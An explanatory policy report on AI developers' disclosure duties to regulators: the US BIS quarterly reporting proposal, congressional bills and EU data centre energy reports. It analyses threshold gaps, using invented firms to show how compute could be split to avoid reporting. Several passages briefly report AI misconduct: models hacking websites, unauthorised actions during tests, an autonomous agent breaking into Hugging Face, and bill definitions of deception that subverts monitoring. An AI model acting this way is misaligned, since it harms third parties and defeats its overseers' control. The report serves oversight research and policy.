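# How much detail AI developers must give regulators about their models, compute, data and other holdings

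## What regulators ask developers to disclose, and the forms a disclosure can take

AI disclosure rules require companies that build advanced AI systems to tell a government office what they have built, what they built it with and how they use it. The European Union, China, the US federal government and several American states have proposed or adopted such rules. The rules cover much the same subjects but differ widely in how much detail they require. Some come with a form that has a line for the location and capacity of each computing site. Others let companies write a few pages in their own words, and many add a clause about "any other information". The level of detail affects whether an official can check a report or compare it with last year's.

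### The holdings

To build an AI model of this sort, a developer sets up a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training process tunes them on data until the program performs well. The tuned values are the model's weights. They are stored in files, and anyone who obtains the files and enough hardware can run the model, so a regulator worried about theft will want to know where the copies are kept and who has access to them.

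Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. It is a crude guide to what the model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. This makes it convenient as a reporting threshold, the size of a model, cluster or company above which a duty to report applies. Several American rules set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and such laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains models above their threshold. Chemicals regulation has long used thresholds too. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes national databases of frontier models, cites the EU's REACH regulation, under which firms must register any substance they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year.

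A cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. Clusters sit in data centres, and the developer often rents both the chips and the building from a cloud provider. Ownership is a separate subject for disclosure because the developer, the owner of the hardware and the holder of a copy of the weights may be three different companies.

Training data is the text, code, images and other material that the developer uses to tune a model's weights. Developers get it from web crawls, publishers' licences, their own users and other models. Copyright holders care about this data, and so do safety officials, who may want to know whether it includes laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens. Developers also use their own models internally, including some they have not released, to write code or run experiments. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of this use unless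 the developer describes it.

### One model, four descriptions

Take an invented company, Calder, which has trained an invented model, Heron.

In an itemised disclosure, the company fills in named fields or lists its holdings one by one. Calder's would give Heron's training compute as 3.0 × 10^26 operations and the training dates as 1 March to 8 June. It would identify the cluster (100,000 chips of a stated type, at a street address in Ohio, drawing up to 150 megawatts) and the cloud company that owns it. It would also list the 41 datasets Calder used and the three places where Calder keeps the weights.

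An official can check the reported compute against the other entries. Suppose a chip of the stated type sustains about 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second during training. The run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the cluster's 100,000 chips would have performed 100,000 × 3.5 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.0 × 10^26 operations. If Calder had reported a tenth of that compute with the same cluster and dates, the entries would contradict each other. The electricity supplier could confirm the load, and an inspector could visit the address.

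A declaration is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Checking the arithmetic tests only correctness, and only weakly, because a company could falsify all the entries consistently. If Calder had a second cluster in Norway and never mentioned it, the figures on the form would still add up.

A summary disclosure describes holdings or findings in narrative or as totals, and the developer largely decides what detail to include. Calder might write that Heron is a large general-purpose model, that it trained the model on leased capacity in North America with public, licensed and synthetic data, and that its tests found no serious risk once safeguards were in place. Even if all of this were true, it would give the official no figures to calculate with. But a summary has room for arguments that don't fit in a form's fields, such as why Calder's engineers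 expect the safeguards to hold.

Now suppose that in July Calder trains a smaller model, Heron Mini, on Heron's outputs and lets it edit the company's code overnight without supervision. Training Heron Mini took far less compute than the threshold, so Calder does not have to file a form for it. A catch-all duty to report anything relevant beyond the listed items could still bring it to the regulator's attention, but only if someone at Calder considers it relevant and is willing to raise it.

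An open-ended power lets the regulator ask for any further information it needs. If the regulator reads in a newspaper that Calder has leased a site in Norway, it can write to ask what runs there, and Calder has to answer. But if the law contains only this power and the itemised form, and the form covers only Heron's own training run, Calder need not mention Norway until the regulator asks.

A catch-all duty requires the developer to volunteer relevant information, and silence can itself be a breach. Under an open-ended power, the office has to ask first, and the developer may lawfully say nothing until it does. People often confuse the two because the wording of either can include "any other information". A catch-all duty fails when the developer misjudges what is relevant, whether by mistake or for convenience. An open-ended power fails when the office doesn't know there is anything to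 ask about.

British financial regulation has both a catch-all duty and an open-ended power, set out close together in *SUP 15.2 Purpose*, a chapter of the handbook that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issues to the firms it supervises. Under the catch-all duty, a firm must file regular reports and also disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". Under the open-ended power, payment service providers must also supply such information as the FCA may direct. The catch-all duty fixes very little in advance. The FCA's *PRIN Sch 2 Notification requirements*, a table of what firms must notify and when, lists the contents of such a notice as "Appropriate disclosure" and the time allowed as "Appropriate". Mills & Reeve's *Self-reporting obligations for regulated financial services firms* calls the duty a potential minefield, because a firm that reports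 too readily may set off an inquiry into a non-issue, while a firm that stays silent risks a sanction.

A law can also list the topics developers must report on without specifying what the reports must contain. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, make this point about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of the largest models to provide "information, reports, or records" on training and on who owned and possessed the weights. Under such wording, a developer could end up submitting a spreadsheet or a three-page letter, depending on the form that an agency later writes.

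Most proposals mix the forms. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would record itemised figures for a model's size in parameters and its compute during training, retraining and post-training, but only a "high-level description" of its architecture and "general information" about hardware. They argue that a registry should require only what its purposes need. That rule is sensible, but people can still disagree about the purposes. A regulator would need the street address of a cluster to find undeclared training runs, but not to know which models exist and whom to hold responsible for them.

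### When, to whom and about what

The same information can be much more or less useful to a regulator depending on when it arrives. Developers file standing reports on a fixed schedule or at a specified event, without being asked. With on-request disclosure, they keep the information ready and hand it over only when the regulator asks. Unlike answers to an open-ended demand for information, the contents of an on-request file can be set by law in advance, field by field, with only the delivery date left open. On-request disclosure spares the regulator filings it would not read and keeps sensitive files at the company, but a false or missing entry can go unnoticed for years.

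The usefulness of a standing report depends heavily on the event that triggers it. McKernon and colleagues want developers to register a model before public deployment and then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. A missed deadline is at least visible, but a model kept for internal use never triggers registration, so Heron Mini would stay off this registry even if it were ten times larger. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report "current and upcoming training runs", so the government would learn of Heron while it was still in training. They leave open whether the trigger should be a date, such as a number of weeks before deployment, or a level of capability or risk, which they concede may be harder to define.

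Disclosure rules can also specify who receives each kind of information. Kolt and colleagues propose that details of development, such as architecture, compute and data, go only to government actors. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Restricting development details to government protects trade secrets and makes it more acceptable to require fine detail. The table for the general scheme mostly calls for descriptions, while the cybersecurity appendix, whose development entries are for government only, calls for lists of training datasets, training hardware including networking equipment, known software vulnerabilities, cloud providers and the physical locations of data centres. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model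 follow instructions is a safeguard but also improves the product, so it could belong in either.

Rivals, researchers and journalists can all check a published filing for mistakes, but only the office's staff can check a confidential one. Publishing information doesn't guarantee that it is useful, though. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide what to publish, who it is for and which decisions it should inform. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the article discusses, and the Partnership is a client of Allison-Hope.) The article's example is a report by the AI company Anthropic on misuse of its models, which is meant for governments, security teams and other developers and is useful to them because it describes particular cases.

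The security argument for secrecy is also stronger for some items than for others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 kinds of public disclosure and found that eight describe the measures they take against theft of their weights. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Companies can evidently publish a description of safeguards at that level of detail, but the argument for withholding a list of unpatched software flaws is stronger.

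Regulators also choose whether developers report per model, per site or per company. A report on Heron alone would leave out Calder's other uses of its chips. A report on the Ohio site would give its power draw but little information about which model it served, and a company-wide total would not show what is at each site. Even for a single model, the figure can depend heavily on which stages of development are counted. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for the later stages of training and their experiments. A rule that counted only the final pre-training run would capture a fifth of the spending. The Index therefore has separate indicators for compute in the final run, compute including research and development,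 and the division of compute among the company's teams.

### Why require reports at all

Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does, and Kolt and colleagues, who come from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, give three goals for narrowing that gap. The first is risk awareness. Existing public records, such as the AI Incident Database with its more than 2,000 reports, cover harms that deployed systems have already caused, but not near misses or dangers that a developer has seen coming. The second is better industry practice. A company that learns of a new dangerous capability in a competitor's model can adjust its own tests and safeguards, and a company that expects scrutiny has more reason to be careful. The third is regulatory visibility, meaning that officials know enough about the technology to set sensible rules. The paper cites early drafts of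 the EU's AI Act, which did not deal with foundation models (the general-purpose models on which developers build other products), as a case of regulators caught off guard.

The case for these goals rests mostly on analogy with aviation, healthcare and finance, where reporting is long established and routine. Reports can leak secrets, damage reputations and expose companies to lawsuits, and a legal duty to disclose safety test results may discourage developers from testing rigorously. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would shield companies from liability arising from what they report, together with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Safe harbours would only partly solve the testing problem, because developers would still have a reason not to test for capabilities they would be embarrassed to disclose. The duty to report results therefore has to come with a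 duty to run the tests.

They also allow for a voluntary scheme, in which companies commit to reporting and might put down a deposit that they get back if they participate in good faith. The record of voluntary disclosure is discouraging. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute (6 × 10^23 operations) for the Index's 2024 edition but gave no figure in 2025.

In the latest edition, from 2025, the thirteen companies averaged about 41 points out of 100. The average was 58 a year earlier, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Nine companies named their compute provider, but only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. Wan and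 colleagues add that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most, so public information is scarcest for the models a compute threshold would cover.

A legal duty to disclose helps only if the regulator can use the details it receives. That depends on what the developer must hand over, what the regulator can infer from it or check against sources the developer does not control, and what the regulator would miss even if the whole report were true.

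## The US proposal for quarterly reports on training runs and computing clusters

The US government's main attempt to collect such details began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from the developers of certain models and from anyone with a large computing cluster.

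Developers had to report if they were building "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to build them. The order used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from attackers, as well as who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were guarded. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software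 flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to replicate itself.

The duty on clusters was narrower and more exact than the duty on developers, which listed subjects but left open how much to say about each. Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Officials could also check reports under one duty against reports under the other. If Calder rented its Ohio cluster, the cloud company would report the site and its capacity, Calder would report the training run, and an official could work out whether a cluster of that size could have carried out that run.

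The order set thresholds that applied until Commerce set its own. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered computing clusters housed in a single data centre, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

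Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The provider would report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Such reports are valuable as a check because they come from someone other than the developer, but the order provided for them only where the customer was foreign.

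Commerce based the two main duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for the national defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. A survey like this covers a single moment and reaches only companies the department already knows about. On 11 September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have turned the survey into a quarterly report from anyone who crossed a threshold.

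### How the quarterly reports would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of Commerce that also runs export controls. Its rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. The definition doesn't mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so Calder's duty to report a cluster in Norway might have depended on whether its Norwegian business was a branch or a subsidiary.

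Two activities triggered a report. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, with each multiply-and-add step counted as two operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster whose machines had network connections of more than 300 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. (BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.)

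BIS raised the networking speed threshold in the cluster test from 100 Gbit/s in the order's interim version to 300 Gbit/s, which would exclude slower clusters. But it also removed the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so several buildings joined by fast enough links would count as one cluster. The links could be indirect. If building A had a fast connection to B, and B to C, all three would belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between A and C.

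Companies would have to notify BIS by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, covering what they had done in the quarter and what they planned for the six months after the due date. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have seven days to answer any clarifying follow-up questions and 14 days to resubmit a filing that BIS found incomplete.

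The six-month look-ahead was the rule's best feature, because the government could learn about a model before the developer had trained it. But it covered only runs a company had already planned. Suppose Calder decides on 20 April to begin a 77-day run immediately. It has already filed its April notice, so the run first appears in the notice of 15 July, nine days after the run ends. Even if BIS sends its questions the same day, Calder has until 14 August to answer them.

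Once a company had filed a report, it would have had to affirm each quarter that it had nothing to report, if that was the case, until it had done so seven times in a row. These affirmations would have helped with completeness, the harder of the two tests of a declaration, because a company hiding a new run would have had to make a false statement on record. The requirement would not have applied to a company that had never filed.

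The rule set dates and deadlines but did not include a form. After receiving a company's notice, BIS would have sent it questions and instructions on the format. The questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics. Three of them repeat the order's subjects (training activities, weights and red-team results) almost word for word. The fourth is other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. In the preamble, BIS presents this topic as part of what section 4.2 requires, but the order's list ends with red-team results, so Commerce seems to have added it.

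In practice, the fourth topic would mostly have given BIS an open-ended power to ask questions, although it reads like a catch-all duty to report. The list governed what BIS would ask, and the developer only had to answer. BIS could have made it a true catch-all by putting the topic's wording into the questionnaire as a question ("report any other activity that presents a national security concern"). A developer in Calder's position would then have had to decide whether having a small model like Heron Mini edit code overnight was such an activity.

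The proposed text was less specific about clusters than the order. The preamble repeats the order's requirement to report the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster, but none of the four topics in the rule itself mentions location or capacity. BIS would surely have asked about both, since the order required it to, but it would have had to rely on the words "may not be limited to". A later administration could therefore have dropped the questions without amending the rule.

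Leaving the form out of the rule would have let BIS rewrite its questions in a week to keep up with fast-changing technology, whereas amending a regulation takes months. But companies commenting on the proposal could not tell how much detail they would have to report, and officials could compare answers from year to year only if the questionnaires stayed much the same.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold.

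### Two firms with equal computing power

Thresholds for single runs and single clusters leave a gap. For example, two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, might each own chips with a combined theoretical maximum of 3 × 10^20 operations per second. Alder keeps all of its chips in one cluster, while Birch has six clusters of 0.5 × 10^20 each, in different states, with only slow links between them.

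At its theoretical maximum of 0.5 × 10^20 operations per second, one of Birch's clusters would perform 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 10^20) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 30% utilisation, the same cluster would need about 77 days.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
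| Holdings | one cluster of 3 × 10^20 operations per second | six clusters of 0.5 × 10^20 operations per second |
| Company total | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Clusters above the 10^20 threshold | 1 | 0 |
| Time for one cluster to reach 10^26 operations, at peak speed | 4 days | 23 days |
| The same, at 30% utilisation | 13 days | 77 days |

Company totals would make the two firms look identical, although Alder can train a model six times as large as Birch can in the same time. Reports on individual clusters would cover Alder's but none of Birch's. Yet any one of Birch's six sites can train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations in under three months, and only the training trigger would bring Birch to BIS's attention.

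Birch can avoid the training trigger too. If it stops each run after 75 days at 30% utilisation, training each model takes about 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. By running all six sites in parallel, Birch can train 24 such models in 300 days, using 2.3 × 10^27 operations in total, or 23 times the threshold, without having to notify BIS.

Continued training of a single model is harder to deal with. After 75 days Birch could save the weights, call the run finished and start a second one from the saved weights. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, which covers both pre-training and later fine-tuning, but the rule has no provision for adding the stages together. BIS might well have treated the two runs as one, but Birch could have argued that they were separate. The obvious fix is to count every operation used to produce the weights, whichever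 run it came from.

Companies could also divide ownership, with one affiliate holding three clusters and another the rest. The rule doesn't specify whether to combine affiliates' holdings, although its definition of a company includes "any other organized group of persons", which might cover a group of affiliates. The cluster test also doesn't specify a number format. A chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same machines could be above or below the 10^20 threshold depending on the format used.

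Most of this would probably happen without any intent to evade. A company may have six medium-sized sites because that is where it could get electricity. The result for the regulator is the same, and it is worse than an omission from a report. BIS would send questions only after a company had notified it of something, so a company that stayed below both thresholds would never receive the open-ended questions that might have uncovered its sites.

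A lower cluster threshold would cover Birch, but it would also require more companies to file, including some with no interest in training large models. Alternatively, regulators could require any company with more than 10^20 operations per second across all its sites to report each cluster above some much smaller size. Alder and Birch would then both have to file, and their filings would look quite different.

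### Burden, legal authority and the risk of a central file

On 11 October 2024, the last day BIS took comments on the proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, submitted *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024). It recommended broader quarterly reports that would give a more valid picture of red-team results and safety practices, a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies could pass on information vital to the national defence, and a registry of chips to track large aggregations of hardware. A chip registry would address the problem with Birch, because an official could add up the chips at all six sites whatever the size of each. The employee channel would help with omissions, which are hard for an official to find from the report alone.

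Companies may reasonably object to the reporting burden, which BIS estimated at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly 80 hours per quarterly report, and nearly 1,700 hours each if only three companies file. Either figure is small for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations. Companies that had already answered the January survey needed to report only changes, and those with nothing new could send a simple notice. The estimate is weak, however, because BIS had not written the questions. An engineer might describe red-team results in a day, but a team might need a month to report every test with its method and outcome.

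The rule would have required companies to report the results of relevant red-team tests but not to run any, so Kolt and colleagues' worry that disclosure duties discourage testing applied here too.

The question of legal authority is harder. The Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually uses this power to survey an industrial sector about employment, supply chains, production and finance. A sceptic can argue that requiring quarterly reports indefinitely on the dangerous abilities of a commercial product goes well beyond studying industrial capacity and amounts to safety regulation, which Congress had not authorised. BIS's own statement about the rule supports this argument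 to some extent, since it called the information vital for ensuring that the technology meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

In the preamble, BIS argued that the government has to know how many American firms can develop the most capable AI models, and whether those models are reliable and secure enough for defence use. It gave the reason that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI models into their products. BIS said the government also has to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. It argued that the assessment has to be continuous because the technology moves fast.

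This argument works better for some items than for others. Questions about who has large clusters and who owns the weights are plainly about industrial capacity. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer is less closely related to it, although a defence contractor would want to know the result. The rule did not get far enough for a court to decide where the limit lies.

BIS acknowledged the security problem, calling the information "extremely sensitive" and asking for advice on how to collect and store it. It also noted that the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. That rule protects companies against officials disclosing their information to competitors, but not against a foreign intelligence service breaking into the database. The Congressional Research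 Service, the research staff of the US Congress, raised a similar concern about a different scheme in its July 2026 briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warning that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

With at most 15 companies filing, the BIS file would have covered nearly the whole American frontier industry. It would have shown who held each company's model weights, how they were protected physically and digitally, and what dangerous abilities the company's own testers had found. This would have been very useful to a spy deciding which company to steal from and how.

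Some of these items are more dangerous for the government to hold than others, though. A thief gains little from learning that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, or that a cluster in Ohio draws 150 megawatts. These figures are also the easiest for an official to check from a desk, by comparing them with one another and with outside records. Descriptions of security measures are the most useful to a thief and the hardest for an official to verify without visiting the site. A safer rule would put the compute figures, dates and cluster list in the quarterly report and leave the security documents with the company, where inspectors could read them. The inspection power in the Defense Production Act seems to allow this, but the proposal did not use it.

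### What federal agencies can demand since the revocation

BIS does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to collect reports on AI but not the power BIS had relied on, which comes from the Defense Production Act. Because the reporting system rested on an executive order, the president could end it by revoking the order, and he did so before the first quarterly notice was due.

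The proposal's nearest federal successor is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies that take part may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results, and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline. The scheme also centres on release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may never be reviewed.

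The administration can still intervene forcefully in a single case. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. It is much easier to learn enough to stop one model than to find out which models and clusters exist.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has the strongest compulsory powers now in use against AI developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC served civil demands on both companies in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, citing Axios, reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing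 materials and privacy policies. The Commission also intends to make senior executives testify under oath. It wants to know whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable model behaviour, including unauthorised actions during tests.

A 50-page demand backed by sworn testimony can get far more detail than a quarterly questionnaire, and officials can compare the documents with what the executives say. But the Commission sent these demands after reports of models hacking websites, and it has to connect its demands to unfair or deceptive practices. If a company quietly built a sixth cluster, the Commission would have no reason to ask about it and no obvious legal basis for doing so.

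The FTC has a broader power under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it order companies to file special reports without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. This power comes closer to a survey of holdings, and because the Commission drafts the questions, it can choose how much detail to require. But each study is separate, so the answers won't show how a company's position changes from quarter to quarter unless the Commission keeps repeating the same questions.

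Export controls provide some information about hardware. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe an interim Commerce Department rule of 16 November that addresses a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has said that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Data from a chip seller is a useful outside check on a developer's account, but these measures concern chips abroad, so they would not reveal Birch's six American sites.

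### What the bills in Congress would list

Congress has not passed a general AI law. The bill that has attracted the most attention is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Like the BIS proposal, it uses a compute threshold, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would cover only developers who train models above 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the duties would grow with the size of the developer and consist of model cards (short published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments.

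The list contains no inventory of clusters, and the most itemised part of the bill covers safety incidents. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or the model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Theft of weights is fairly easy to identify, but deciding whether deception has materially increased a catastrophic risk requires a judgement that the developer makes first.

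The government would learn about large training runs and computing clusters under way from quarterly notices of the BIS kind, but it learns from an incident report only that something has gone wrong. The difference matters for the bill's strongest power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to know that an unreleased model exists before making that finding, and would probably learn of it from an incident report, an auditor or an employee.

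Trahan is now rewriting the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Her outline, released on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the original bill would have overridden them. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about the use of AI to build AI. Trahan's office had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear how detailed the new disclosures would be.

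Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, and Politico published the leaked text on 16 October 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says the draft's requirements include safety frameworks, transparency reports on new models, whistleblower protections and incident reports to Commerce. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically assess the developers and their models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the department. The term means a foreseeable danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

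Commerce would therefore have a second source inside each company, which it would not have had under the BIS proposal. According to press accounts, though, the evaluator would have to alert Commerce only when the danger is imminent. Otherwise, the department would depend largely on what the developer itself published or reported. The accounts do not mention a schedule of training runs or a list of clusters.

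Most of the criticism of the draft concerns the power to stop a model. To suspend one, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On 20 October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would change the draft. In early November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

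In the policy framework on which Anthropic based the bill, a company has to meet two conditions before the rules apply to it. Its models must be very large, and it must have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Birch cannot get below the spending threshold by dividing its chips among six sites, but it could still escape the rules by keeping every model below whatever size counts as "very large".

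The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, measures training in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, and that an operator offering a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold in operations rises without any vote in Congress. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip sustains 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, as Calder's do, then $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, it buys 1.3 × 10^26.

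Companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That break-in prompted the bill but would probably not have been reportable under it. The bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to third parties, and the break-in began during an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

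Other proposals also concentrate on incidents. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* would have certain model developers report to the Commerce Department. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell under which developers would promptly report loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

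None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a tracker entry for the FRONTIER Act, lists no action since the House referred the bill to committees on the day it was introduced. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Lieu wants his shutdown bill to pass before then and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

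Of these proposals, Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, introduced in July 2026, is the most likely to produce figures for individual sites. It would require data centres to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use. The bill comes from the debate over electricity and is not meant to track training runs, but energy use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site can do. Calder's Ohio cluster draws 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips. At that rate, and with a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations per second per chip, each of Birch's six sites would hold 50,000 chips and draw about 75 megawatts. Energy reports broken down by site would show all six.

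## The European Union's site-by-site energy reports from data centres

The European Union already collects energy figures from individual data centres. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires the reports, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what they must contain. Operators must report on any data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kW, unless the site serves only defence and civil protection.

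The 500 kW threshold is very low by AI standards. Calder's Ohio cluster draws 1.5 kW per chip, so a 500 kW site could hold about 330 such chips. The American proposal's cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000. The EU scheme should therefore cover every site in the Union that an AI regulator might care about, along with many others.

### What operators file and who can read it

Operators file a separate report for each data centre, even when several share a campus. If Birch's six sites were in the EU, Birch would have to file six reports, although none of the sites reaches the American cluster threshold.

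According to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, from the operators' group the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), the reporting form has seven fields on the data centre and its operation, 18 on energy and sustainability, two on computing and storage capacity, and four on data traffic. The fields include the owner, the operator, the municipality and the month the site opened. They also include installed IT power (the combined power demand of the computing equipment), floor area, total energy use, the energy used by the IT equipment alone, water use, reused heat and renewable energy.

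The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 operators have had to report by 15 May each year. Each report covers the previous calendar year. Operators file through a national scheme where their country has one, and otherwise directly into a European database. The regulation requires almost purely itemised disclosure, with no catch-all duty and no power for the authorities to ask for anything further.

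The Commission can read every entry, and each member state can read those from its own territory. The public sees only national and EU totals for sites, IT power, energy and water, a breakdown of sites by size, and some average ratios. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. The largest size class starts at 10 MW, so the public breakdown would put an 11 MW site in the same class as a 150 MW one like Calder's.

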